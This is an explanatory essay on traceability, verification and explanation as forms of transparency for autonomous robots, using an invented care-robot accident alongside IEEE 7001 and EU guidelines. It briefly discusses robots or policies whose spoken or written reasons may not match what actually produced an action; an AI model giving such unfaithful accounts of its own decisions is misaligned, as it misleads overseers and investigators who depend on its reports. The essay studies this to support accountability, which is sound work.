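# Traceability and verification as forms of transparency for autonomous robots

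## What transparency means for a robot that decides for itself

An autonomous robot selects its own next action from what its sensors pick up, without a person choosing each movement. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, robot vacuum cleaners and assistance robots for older people. Such a robot is transparent to the extent that people with a stake in its behaviour can get honest information about what caused that behaviour. The information can come from an explanation, which is an account of why the robot acted, worded for a particular listener. It can also come from traceability and verification, which do not depend on the robot explaining anything. Traceability means that engineers build the robot to keep records, so that somebody else can later follow an action back to the inputs, software, decisions and people that produced it. Verification means that they check the robot's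 behaviour against a stated requirement, by proof, testing or monitoring.

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey in which transparency appeared in 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, more than any other principle. They add that each document defines it differently, and usually vaguely.

### Sensing, deciding and acting

Most accounts of a robot start from a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *A definition of AI* (2018), written by a panel advising the European Commission, illustrates it with a floor-cleaning robot. A camera takes a picture of the floor, which the software receives as a string of ones and zeros and must interpret to judge whether the floor is clean or dirty. The software then picks the action that suits its goal, starting the vacuum if the floor is dirty and staying still otherwise. It sends a signal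 to the actuators, which are the motors and other parts that do the physical work. Cleaning changes the floor, so the next picture looks different, and the loop begins again.

A robot's decision comes between the sensor reading and the command, and it can go wrong in more than one place. If a robot vacuums a clean floor, an onlooker can't tell whether it misread the image or read it correctly and chose the wrong action. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more serious case, in which a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The car's perception software misclassified the situation, and its planning software then began to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was.

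The expert group calls its own description of AI a "very crude oversimplification", and it fits newer robots even less well. In many of them, a learned policy, which is a trained neural network that turns sensor data into robot actions, handles every step of the loop between sensing and acting. The current type is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produces movements. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined two of these models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. In both, one network converts the images and the instruction into long lists of numbers, and a second network uses those numbers to turn random noise, step by step, into a short sequence of movements. The software never has to record a statement such as "the floor is dirty".

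Wulff and Cangelosi tested whether the instruction affects the movement at all or the models mostly go by what the camera shows. They took moments from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks, altered the instructions, and measured where and how strongly the changes affected the second network. In both models, an empty instruction or a reversed direction, such as "right" for "left", had a strong effect. Naming an object that was not in the scene had comparatively little effect. No robot moved during the experiment, and it measured the instruction's influence, not whether the models understood it. Even this limited finding required a controlled study of the networks' insides, and Wulff and Cangelosi write that the mechanisms behind such models' behaviour "remain largely a black box".

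### A fall, and a robot wandering about

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the need for transparency with an invented case. Rose, an elderly woman, lives in a retirement complex with an assistance robot. It fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine, and should call for help if she falls or stops moving. A neighbour finds Rose collapsed on the floor. The robot has raised no alarm, and a paramedic notices it moving between the living area and the kitchen, apparently without aim. Rose recovers, and her family want to know what happened.

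Robots of this kind are still rare. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes one at work but calls home robots that are both helpful and lifelike still mostly a pipe dream. Where these robots work matters more than how many there are, though. Factory robots work behind safety cages, with trained operators, in spaces laid out to suit the machine. A care robot works close to untrained people who may be frail or confused, in rooms that change from day to day. Winfield and colleagues expect accidents to be more common there for these reasons.

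Different people would ask different questions about Rose's robot. Her family would ask whether it caused the fall, why it stayed silent, and whether they can leave it with her. A safety certifier, working before the accident, would have asked what evidence there was that the fall alarm works, and under what conditions. An accident investigator would ask what happened, why, and what has to change to prevent it happening again. A court would ask who is responsible, and the candidates include the robot's maker and the company that runs the building.

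An investigator and a court may want the same data but with very different rules on how it can be used. Winfield and colleagues point out that in aviation, the findings of a major inquiry may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. The rule exists so that people speak openly to investigators, but it doesn't help a family suing a manufacturer.

In the story, the investigators find out what happened by interviewing witnesses, photographing the flat and reading the data from a recorder inside the robot, which Winfield and colleagues call an ethical black box. The robot had been losing its connection to the flat's central hub on and off for 24 hours, including the time of the fall. Its fall detection relied partly on data from sensors around the home, which reached it through that hub. Its own sensors were producing errors, almost certainly because the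 cleaner had wiped the robot down with disinfectant every week, as the complex required. Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but its signal also relied on the hub and would not have got through. The robot did not cause the fall, but it failed at one of its main safety functions, largely because of faults in the equipment and routines around it.

The approach is attractive because nobody in the story has to ask the robot to explain itself. But Winfield and colleagues invented both the accident and the evidence, so the case can illustrate how an inquiry would run but not show that real records would be as helpful. They note that without a recorder, the family would depend on the goodwill of the manufacturer, which might not be able to find out what happened either.

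### One definition, five audiences

The IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes many electronics standards, has tried to turn this need into something an assessor can test. The paper on its draft standard P7001 defines transparency as information passed from a system or its designers to a stakeholder, meaning anyone with an interest in the system. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form and at a level of detail that are meaningful to the recipient.

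The mention of designers widens the definition, so a maker can supply part of the transparency in written records, such as one explaining why the engineers routed every alarm through one hub. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) distinguishes "assurance transparency", which covers the human decisions made over a system's life, from "machine transparency", which covers what goes on inside the machine.

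The last condition, about form, leads to the standard's five groups of stakeholders. Alan Winfield, the roboticist who chaired the working group, had already sketched them in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), with the remark that an elderly relative does not need the same understanding of her care robot as the engineer who repairs it. In the P7001 paper the groups are these:

- **Users**, who need a simple way to understand what the robot is doing and to predict what it will do next. Rose might ask, "What would you do if I fell down?"
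- **The general public and bystanders**, who should be able to tell that the machine is a machine, and to learn what data it collects about them. Rose's neighbour and her cleaner belong here, since the robot's cameras record them too.
- **Safety certification agencies**, which need at least a technical specification and documents showing how the maker checked the robot. A stricter assessment may call for the source code and, for a robot that learns, details of its training data.
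- **Incident and accident investigators**, who need the events leading up to the accident and, ideally, the robot's internal decision-making just before it.
- **Lawyers and expert witnesses**, who draw on what the other groups have, and may also want the company's records of quality management and ethical risk assessment.

The standard grades a robot from 0 to 5 for each group, and the grades are independent. The lowest passing grades are easy to reach. Under the draft, a robot complied if it reached level 1 for just one group, and level 1 for users requires a user manual. Winfield and colleagues warn that a bare statement of compliance would mislead, so a maker should report the grade for every group.

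IEEE approved the draft as a full standard, IEEE 7001-2021, in December 2021 and published it on 4 March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). The standard is still active, IEEE lists no amendments or corrections, and the working group has no revision under way. Its requirements therefore date from before vision-language-action models became common in robotics, although its scope includes systems that use machine learning.

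### Traceability, explainability and communication

The IEEE divides transparency by audience, while *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, divides it by kind of information. The guidelines make transparency one of seven requirements, with three elements: traceability, explainability and communication. In Rose's flat, traceability would be the stored data that let investigators see the connection drop. Explainability would be an account of the robot's behaviour that Rose could follow. Communication means telling people from the start that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do, so somebody would have told Rose on the first day that the fall alarm stops working when the hub goes down.

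The guidelines are not binding, but their division has lasted. Recital 27 of the EU's AI Act, which *Transparency Obligations* quotes, also describes transparency in terms of traceability, explainability and informing people. Yang and colleagues list traceability and explainability separately too, and argue that both need rethinking for robots, because their decisions depend on sensor readings that change from moment to moment. They add an item that software alone does not need, disclosure of the state of the hardware. For example, anyone who studied only the software of Rose's robot would have missed the disinfectant.

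The separation matters because a robot can have one element without another. A robot might store every sensor reading without explaining itself in a way Rose could understand. Another might answer all her questions fluently but keep no record that an investigator could use to check the answers.

### Verification and validation

Records are useful mainly after something has happened, but checks can be done earlier. Engineers distinguish two kinds, verification and validation. The P7001 paper summarizes verification as the question "is this system right?" and validation as "is this the right system?"

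Suppose the designers of Rose's robot had required it to place a call if a person lies on the floor for more than thirty seconds while the hub is online. A requirement precise enough to check is a specification. Testers could verify the robot by laying a dummy on the floor of every room, a few hundred times, and counting the calls. In verification, the specification stays fixed and testers check only whether the robot meets it.

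Validation checks whether the specification itself is right. In the story, the recorder showed that the robot had noticed its lost connection and asked aloud for help several times. If the designers had specified that response, the robot would have passed every test of it. But the only person likely to hear was Rose, who most likely did not understand the problem, so nobody fixed it. The investigators recommend that the robot instead alert a maintenance engineer over a backup channel. The thirty-second rule has a similar flaw because it applies only "while the hub is online", so a robot could satisfy it and still have been useless on the day Rose fell.

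Verification makes a robot more transparent only if the evidence reaches somebody outside the company that made it. For this reason, the P7001 paper would give certifiers whatever they need to repeat the checks themselves at the higher levels of transparency. Even then, a certifier can learn from the evidence that the robot will call for help under stated conditions, but learn little about why it behaved oddly on a particular occasion.

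### When nobody can explain the decision

According to IEEE, the principle behind the published standard is that people should always be able to understand how and why a system behaved as it did. Learned policies make this difficult. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes most of these models as end-to-end black boxes, and a robot that cannot explain its actions to its user is harder to debug and trust.

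The P7001 working group left two questions about transparency open. Its members disagreed over whether a plain log is enough or needs context. Context makes a log easier to understand, but context supplied by the system is also an interpretation, which may be biased or wrong. They also asked whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand the behaviour that the parts produce together, as may happen with a deep neural network.

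A bad connection, damaged sensors and a cleaning routine caused Rose's accident, and an investigator can identify all three. The problem is hardest when the cause lies inside a neural network. Suppose the hub had been online and the sensors clean, and the network had received a clear image of a woman on the floor but produced the command to carry on towards the kitchen. A good recorder would store the image and the command. It could also store the millions of numbers the network computed in between, but no one knows how to interpret them. How far can records and checks make a robot transparent when nobody can explain its decisions?

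## What it takes to trace a robot's decision

Many logs record too little for anyone to trace a robot's action back to what produced it. *Auditable Agents* (2026), which is about software agents, gives the example of an agent that queries a database. The agent's log shows that it made the call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can work out from the log what the agent did. For Rose's care robot, the equivalent would be an entry such as "moved to kitchen" with no record of what caused the move.

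### Tracing back and tracing forward

Engineers also use "traceability" for links that run forward, from a requirement to the parts of the product that fulfil it. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes the software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines traceability as the degree to which a relationship can be established between things such as requirements, system elements and verifications. NASA requires its project managers to maintain links in both directions between each software requirement and the related hazards, design components, code, tests and known failures to conform.

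A forward trace leads from the thirty-second rule for Rose's fall alarm to the fall-detection design, then to its code, and then to the tests with a dummy. An assessor can follow it before anyone gets hurt, and may notice a part of the design that no test covers. A backward trace starts from what happened in Rose's flat.

Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) treats it as one principle that people must be able to establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose. The inquiry into Rose's fall shows why the makers' reasons matter. Its investigators find that every alarm depended on the hub. Without design records, they can't tell whether the engineers considered a hub failure and accepted the risk, or never thought of it. They therefore don't know whether the company needs to correct how it judges risks or how it finds hazards.

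Such records are often missing. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point out that programming tools automatically keep a history of every version of the code, while decisions about changing requirements are recorded in improvised notes at best. They also warn that documentation can become a ritual, and that having many irrelevant and incorrect documents can be worse than having none.

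### Working back from a movement

To see what a backward trace requires, suppose that an investigator tries to find out what caused one of the trips Rose's robot made to the kitchen.

An investigator needs a record of both the robot's commands and its actual movement, because wheels slip, motors stall and people push robots out of the way. With the commands alone, an investigator could blame the software for the effects of a dragging wheel. The recorder that Winfield and colleagues propose in the care-robot study therefore stores the motor commands along with the measured joint positions.

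The trace must next show the decision and its alternatives. The robot might have gone to the kitchen to fetch a drink or to look for Rose, and its movement could be the same in either case. If it was looking for her, the wandering was a reasonable response to a lost connection. The alternatives matter because the robot didn't call for help. Engineers should change how the software ranks its options if it considered a call and ranked it too low, or change the detection if a call was never an option because nothing had detected a fall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers of autonomous agents to log rejected plans for similar reasons.

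A decision also depends on internal state, which is what the software carries over from earlier moments, such as its map or its estimate of where Rose is. The investigators in the story think the robot was out of earshot most likely because it didn't know where she was. To confirm this, they would need its estimate of her position at each moment, including any period when it had none. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) note in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that much of the evidence closest to an AI system's decision exists only briefly in memory and that systems rarely save it. A neighbour who switches the robot off, even to help, might destroy this evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first.

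Investigators need the inputs that the robot received. A photograph of the flat shows where Rose lay, but not what the robot's sensors registered after months of exposure to disinfectant. Without the recorded sensor readings, investigators might assume that the robot had a clear view of her and blame the recognition software.

They need the same software, including the same trained model and settings, to find out what it does with those readings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that companies often update models without announcing it, and they say it is an open problem how an outsider can confirm which version was running. If the maker of Rose's robot had sent out an update the day after her fall, anyone who then tested the robot would be examining the wrong program.

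People intervene too. Rose's robot takes commands by voice or from a phone app, so a relative could have used the app to send it to the kitchen. The cleaner's weekly wipe was also an intervention, but no log on the robot would have recorded it. The investigators learned about it by interviewing her.

All these records need a common clock. The robot had no record of Rose's fall, so the investigators had to work out the time of the fall from other evidence. They then matched that time to the robot's log and found that the connection had been failing. If the robot's clock had been ten minutes wrong, the log might have shown a working connection when she fell.

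Finally, the trace has to end with a named person or organisation. *From Traceability to Justifiability* quotes a design principle from NIST, the US standards institute, that security-relevant actions should be traceable to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise includes responsible parties in its account of traceability. The story's inquiry is weak on this point because it recommends advising the cleaner not to use disinfectant on the robot, although she was following the retirement complex's instructions. The recommendation should go to whoever wrote those instructions and whoever at the manufacturer decided what cleaning the sensors had to withstand.

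### The IEEE's levels for accident investigators

The IEEE's transparency standard sets levels for some of the items on this list. Winfield and colleagues summarise the draft's levels for accident investigators, as they apply to robots, as follows. Each level includes the ones below it.

| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, and can play it back |
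| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A log in an open or industry-standard format that also contains high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those high-level decisions, also in the log |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The summary doesn't mention the software version or a responsible party at any level, so a robot could score 5 and still have gaps in its trace. Some of that information might come from the documents that the standard requires for certifiers and lawyers.

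Level 2 was already technically easy in 2021. Level 3 was harder, mainly because robots in general had no standard log format. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues have since drafted one for social robots in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). Level 4 is the hard step because reasons arise inside the control system, which the programming interface a maker opens to outsiders doesn't normally reach. Another company could build a recorder that reads the sensors and motors, but it would need the maker's cooperation to log reasons. The P7001 paper's example specification, for a hospital cleaning robot, stops at level 3 on the grounds that the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn.

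Even a maker willing to explain its robot's decisions needs software that produces reasons for them. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes a design for this called TRACE. Its planner generates several candidate actions, compares them, and stores the chosen command with the alternatives, the rationale and the conditions under which it would have chosen differently. In one simulated case, a warehouse robot detects a worker 1.5 metres away and stops. The log records the distance and a collision risk of 0.70. It also records that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and carried on if the risk had been below 0.2.

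Temel counts a decision d as reconstructable only if the log contains all three main items:

DR(d) = 1[action in log] × 1[alternatives in log] × 1[rationale in log]

Each bracket equals 1 if the item is present and 0 if it is missing, so one gap makes the whole score 0. Temel reports 98.1% over 500 simulated decisions. But Temel set the rates at which gaps occurred in the simulation, such as a 2% chance of a cut-off rationale, so the result largely reflects those settings. The paper also counts 23 incomplete records, which would make the score 95.4%. No investigator tried to reconstruct anything. The formula checks whether a rationale is present, not whether it is true.

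### When a learned policy has no decision step

TRACE can list alternatives because its planner compares them. Many learned policies have no such stage. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, writes the basic form as

π(Aₜ | oₜ), with Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊H₋₁]

Here oₜ is the robot's input at time t, made up of its camera images, the instruction, and its joint readings. The policy π turns this input into a "chunk" Aₜ of H future actions. No term in the formula corresponds to "look for Rose" or "fetch a drink".

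The best unit to treat as a decision is one complete call of the network, from the observation to the chunk. Treating every small movement as a decision would mislead an investigator. In the test setup of *Physical Canvas* (2026), three robot policies run at ten steps per second. Two produce 32 steps at a time and the third, π0.5, produces 16. None takes a new observation until it has finished the chunk. With 32 steps, the last movement starts 3.1 seconds after the observation it was based on. If Rose fell one second into a 32-step chunk, the robot would continue for another 2.2 seconds with movements computed while she was still standing. A log that paired each movement with the newest image would wrongly suggest that the robot had detected her on the floor and ignored her.

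Some robots observe again before completing a chunk, so the log must record both the number of actions predicted and the number carried out. *vla.cpp* (2026), which describes software for running these models, treats these as separate numbers.

Alternatives are harder to identify. Many of these networks start each chunk from random noise, and different noise can produce a different movement. *CycleVLA* (2026) uses this to draw several action sequences from one policy and choose among them. A log could list the rejected sequences as real alternatives. If a robot draws only one sequence, investigators can draw more afterwards, but these would be movements the robot could have made but never compared.

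Some designs do contain an intermediate step that a recorder can store. The survey writes these hierarchical policies as a product:

π(Aₜ | o₀:ₜ) = π_low(Aₜ | Iₜ, qₜ, zₜ) × π_high(zₜ | I₀:ₜ, ℓ)

The high-level part takes the images so far, I₀:ₜ, and the instruction ℓ, and produces zₜ, which can be a subtask in words, a path, a picture of the goal or a general motion command. The low-level part turns zₜ, the current images Iₜ and the joint readings qₜ into movement. Logging zₜ would meet the IEEE's demand for a record of high-level decisions. If the log read "go to the kitchen" while Rose lay in plain view, investigators would know the error came before the low-level part. They still wouldn't know why, because a network also produced zₜ. Some policies also write out their reasoning in words, but Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) caution in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They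 Say?* that researchers have little understanding of whether this reasoning reflects the actual decision process.

*VLM-DEWM* (2026) describes the consequence for factories, where operators want to know whether a part jammed during assembly because something blocked the camera, the robot's position estimates had drifted, or a step began before its conditions were met. A model that maps images directly to movements has no separate variable for any of these causes, so their question has no well-defined answer.

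Another approach traces the behaviour back to the training data. The measure of interest is how much some result f would change if engineers removed one training example zᵢ and trained again:

influence of zᵢ ≈ f(model trained without zᵢ) − f(model trained with everything)

Retraining once for every example would take too much computation. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains how influence functions estimate the difference from the trained model alone, by calculating how f would change if the example's weight changed slightly. *CUPID* (2025) applies this to the human demonstrations from which robots learn. It runs the policy repeatedly, scores each run, and estimates how much more likely each demonstration made the actions in the good and bad runs.

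This extends the trace to the people who recorded each demonstration and those who chose to include it. But it is weaker evidence than a log for an accident inquiry, because CUPID's final score for a demonstration concerns average performance over many runs, while an inquiry is about one event. The score also estimates the outcome of a retraining that nobody has carried out.

### Robots that keep learning, share control or work together

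If a robot keeps learning at home, its factory version number soon stops identifying the software it runs. Suppose Rose exercises on the floor every morning and cancels each false alarm, and the robot learns to wait longer before raising one. Its failure on the day she fell would then trace back to weeks of cancelled alarms. Investigators would need copies of the model saved during those weeks, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend keeping such copies for AI systems generally.

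They would also need the experience it learned from. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) builds on a method called TracIn, which gives a training example z the score

TracIn(z) = Σⱼ ηⱼ ∇f(θⱼ) · ∇ℓ(θⱼ, z)

The sum runs over the training steps j that used the example z. Here θⱼ is the model at step j, ηⱼ is the size of that step, and ℓ is the error that training is meant to reduce. The product of the two gradients measures whether reducing the error on z also moved f, the behaviour under investigation. Calculating the sum requires the model from each of these steps, so somebody must have saved those versions or be able to rebuild them. In Rose's case, the training examples would also be recordings of her at home.

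A remote operator who takes over is a second decision-maker, so the log must show who was in control at each moment, what the operator could see, what they commanded and when the robot carried it out. If the video arrives half a second late and the robot moves at half a metre per second, the operator sees the robot 25 centimetres behind its real position. An entry that reads only "operator in control" would omit this delay. The care-robot study cites research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for failures they only partly controlled.

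When several robots work together, one may use another's conclusion as input. Bezerra and Yamazaki (2026), in *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating*, built 350 artificial scenarios in which robots and sensors report on a piece of equipment, sometimes late or contradicting one another. Each report includes its source, its confidence, when the event happened and when the report arrived, and a link shows when a correction replaces an earlier claim. In Rose's flat, a delayed message that she was in bed could reach the robot after she had fallen. If the robot had only the arrival time, the message would look like new evidence that she was safe.

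Bezerra and Yamazaki had language models judge the equipment's condition after each new report. Accuracy rose and fell between reports, and checking only the final answer missed the earlier errors. A robot may act on one of those temporary errors, so a trace needs to record the shared belief at the time of the action. For one model, deleting the information about which sensor measured what lowered accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in the scenarios that depended on it. Somebody also has to keep the separate logs consistent, and the Singapore Consensus assigns that job to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents.

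### Could an exact replay replace a record of reasons?

If reasons are so hard to log, investigators might prefer to rerun the robot's original software on the stored inputs and let it decide again. Playing back a recording is not enough to study the decision. The tool in *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay* (2022), for example, sends out stored messages at their original times, so the robot only repeats its movements.

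If it makes the same decision, they can experiment by replacing the damaged sensors' readings with clean ones and seeing whether the fall alarm goes off. Why-because analysis, the care-robot study's method of inquiry, also tests whether an event would still have happened without a suspected cause. For a learned policy, such an experiment may be better evidence than a logged reason, because it doesn't depend on the robot's own explanation.

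An exact replay is difficult, first because timing can vary between runs. Many robots use ROS 2, software that passes messages between their components. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector that finds objects in camera images and a planner that computes a command every 20 milliseconds from the detector's latest result. In one run, the planner's command at 40 milliseconds uses the result from the third image. In another, the detector takes slightly longer, so the same command uses the result from the second image. The robot may then behave differently, even though the inputs and code are identical.

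Huang and colleagues solve this by fixing when each component reads and writes. In their example, the detector takes in an image at 30 milliseconds and releases its result at 55, even if it finishes early. The message takes a fixed 4 milliseconds to arrive, so it is always there when the planner reads at 60. They prove that the application then has only one possible behaviour for given inputs and starting conditions. In *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, Teper (2026) fixes the order of execution by running unmodified ROS 2 software under a coordination language. In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) get identical simulation results on different processors. All three methods make new runs repeatable. To trace an accident that an ordinary robot has already had, investigators would need a record of which message each component used.

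The proof by Huang and colleagues also assumes that each component always gives the same output for the same input and state. A policy that starts from random noise meets this assumption only if the recorder stores the noise. Storing the seed, the number from which a computer generates the noise, may not be enough. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that image generators on graphics processors can produce different outputs from the same seed, depending on what else the processor handles in the same batch.

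Rounding can make the same neural network give different results on different processors. If a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Neural networks add very long lists of numbers, and processors divide this work in different ways. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), one device typically repeats its own results, but two processor designs may add in different orders. Investigators should therefore keep the robot's own computer if they can. *Hawkeye* (2026) aims to reproduce a graphics processor's results exactly on an ordinary processor, and *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) avoids the problem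 on some small devices by using whole numbers.

Most rounding differences would barely alter a movement, but one could change the robot's action when the software is close to switching between two. A larger problem is that the stored inputs stop being valid once the replayed robot acts differently from the real one. If it turns left where the real one turned right, there is no data for what its camera would have recorded, so investigators need a simulator to continue.

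Replay also requires the software. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a company using somebody else's model usually has logs but not the model itself, and an outside regulator may have only inputs and outputs. Rose's family could read a log of reasons, or hire somebody to read it, but they would depend on the manufacturer for a replay.

In some robots, investigators can recover the reasons for a decision by replaying it, so the maker doesn't need to have stored them. If a planner scores its options, running it again on the same inputs and state will regenerate the scores. A learned policy has no list of reasons to recover, so running it again regenerates only the movement and the network's internal numbers. Investigators can still find out by experiment which inputs the movement depended on.

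## How a record differs from an explanation

Most people who wanted to know why a robot had gone to the kitchen would ask it rather than rerun its software. Its answer would be an explanation, worded for the person who asked, and could differ a good deal from the log of the same trip.

### Three accounts of one trip to the kitchen

Suppose Rose's robot had set off for the kitchen on the morning of her fall. Its log might contain the entry "10:42:07, hub offline, user position unknown, goal find_user, command go_to kitchen". Weeks later, an investigator might place that entry in a timeline: the hub connection fails at 10:25, Rose falls at about 10:30, the robot leaves for the kitchen at 10:42, and the neighbour arrives at 11:15. If someone had been there to ask why it was leaving, the robot might have answered, "I'm looking for Rose."

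| | Log line | Timeline | Spoken answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what selects the content | Engineers, before the accident | An investigator, after the accident | The robot's software, when somebody asks |
| Audience | Engineers and investigators | The family, the manufacturer, a court | The person asking |
| Timing | As the event happens | Weeks or months later | Within seconds |
| Typical error | A wrong reading, clock or label | True entries joined by a wrong cause | A plausible reason that did not produce the action |

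All three accounts could be true and still leave out different things. The log line omits the fall because the robot never detected it. The timeline includes it only because the investigator worked out the time from other evidence. The spoken answer omits the broken connection, which a visitor would most need to know about.

A log can accurately record a wrong measurement. If a sensor damaged by disinfectant registered an occupied room as empty, the log would contain the entry "no person detected". A timeline can mislead even if every entry is correct, because readers tend to assume that earlier events caused later ones. A robot's spoken answer can give a reason that played no part in its decision, and nobody could discover this unless the robot had also kept a record to compare it with.

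### Where the IEEE and the EU put explanation

The draft IEEE standard treats explainability as one part of transparency. Winfield and colleagues report that it defines explainability as the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". By this definition, a log that only an engineer can read may make a robot transparent to the engineer, but it doesn't make it explainable. The drafters also write that deep neural networks are a challenge to explainability, "if not necessarily to transparency in general".

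The standard's levels for users follow from this. Level 1 is a user manual, and level 2 is an interactive version of it, such as a simulation. Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if…?". Level 5 is not yet defined. Unlike the levels for investigators, the user levels don't build on each other, and none of them requires a stored log. A robot could therefore reach level 3 for users but level 0 for investigators, and explain its actions without keeping a record to check those explanations against.

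The European Commission's guidelines instead list traceability and explainability separately, so a maker following them has to address both and can't substitute a robot's fluent explanations for records. The IEEE scheme gives the same protection only if somebody asks for the grades for both groups. Its advantage is that it always addresses who can use the information, which a bare requirement to keep logs does not.

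### Is a log that nobody can interpret transparent?

The case against a plain log, one side of the IEEE working group's dispute, goes as follows:

1. Transparency means passing on information about the causes of an action in a form that is meaningful to the recipient.
2. A log that nobody can interpret is not meaningful to any recipient.
3. Storing such a log therefore doesn't make a robot transparent.
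4. To make the log meaningful, a person or a program has to add context, by choosing the entries that matter and saying how they are connected.

One can accept the first premise and still reply that the same definition also requires the information to be honest. Context supplied by the robot's own software makes the robot easier to understand, but somebody who receives only that interpretation can't detect an error in it, so the robot becomes harder to understand correctly.

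Both arguments are sound up to a point. The reply is strong against a robot that offers explanations in place of a log, but much weaker if the log remains available for comparison. The context also doesn't have to come from the robot, because an investigator can add it later, perhaps with better tools. The highest IEEE level for investigators requires the designers to supply tools for visualising the log. But nobody can recover a missing log from an explanation, which is a good reason to store the record first and explain it afterwards. There is also good reason to use separate software for the explanation, since a recorder should observe the robot without influencing it.

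Like an explanation, a plain log contains interpretation. An engineer chooses a label such as "find_user" and decides which state of the program should produce it. If the robot enters that state whenever it has nothing else to do, the label is misleading, and so is every explanation that uses it.

### Showing people what the robot is doing

Showing a record live to untrained people is one way to find out whether they can use it. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) did this in *Improving Robot Transparency* with R5, a small tracked robot that searches a space for people. Its program has six prioritized "drives": sleep, protect the motors, look ahead while moving, detect a human, avoid an obstacle, and roam. The priority of sleep starts very low and rises until the robot has slept. A screen showed observers a diagram of the drives, without explanation, and highlighted each drive as it became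 active.

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, and 23 of them saw a version that included the diagram. All 45 then described in their own words what the robot's task was, why its lights flashed and what the person in the video was doing. A researcher marked the answers without knowing which video each participant had seen. The average score was 1.86 out of 6 without the diagram and 3.39 with it (p = 0.0065).

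The second experiment used the real robot, in a pen at a science centre in Bristol, with 55 adult visitors. The researchers switched the screen on for some periods and off for others. Average scores were 1.89 without it and 3.52 with it (p = 0.0013). The visitors who saw the diagram on the screen were eight years younger on average, and more of them had science or engineering degrees, which may account for part of the difference. In the video experiment, the two groups were closely matched and the improvement was about the same size.

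Even with the diagram, people missed over 40% of the marks. Some participants with technical degrees thought the robot was making a 3D map or heading for a black spot in a picture. In the video experiment, 65% of those who saw the diagram believed the robot was "thinking", compared with 36% of those who didn't see it. This difference was only just statistically significant, and it wasn't significant among the visitors in Bristol. Those who saw the diagram didn't rate the robot as more intelligent. Wortham and colleagues had expected that seeing how the robot worked would make people less likely to believe it was thinking.

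The diagram is closer to a record than to an explanation, since it showed what the program was doing but gave no reasons. The researchers still edited it heavily, hiding the lower levels of the program and displaying little more than the drives, whose names are ordinary English. *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017) argues that some editing like this is unavoidable. A robot can make decisions faster than a person can follow them, and the paper cites research in which people without technical training neither understood nor remembered sensor data. It recommends an overview for most users and full detail for developers.

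In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot speak its choices of behaviour aloud, and observers' understanding improved about as much as it did with a screen. None of these experiments compared a live record with a worded explanation, so they don't show which is better. They also depended on a robot whose program already had a short list of named priorities, which a learned policy doesn't have.

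### A "why" button that answers from the log

In *The “why did you do that?” button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020) built software that composes its answers from stored events. It works with robots whose high-level decisions come from an explicit program of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief here is a stored statement such as "the robot is at position (5, 5)". A plan has a triggering event, a condition that must hold, and a list of steps. Engineers can also prove statements about the reasons of an agent built this way.

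While the program runs, it logs each change to its beliefs and goals, each condition that held, each plan it selected and each action it carried out. When a user asks about an action, the software searches backwards through these events. In simplified form, the rule is:

why(action a) = the program selected a plan containing a, because condition g held and event e had triggered the plan

The search finds the most recent plan selection that fits. A robot may work on several plans in turn, so each line of activity has an identification number. This stops the software from explaining one activity by the events of another. By default, the answer ends with the reason for choosing the plan. The user can click on parts of the answer to go further back, for example to ask why the robot believed it was at (5, 5).

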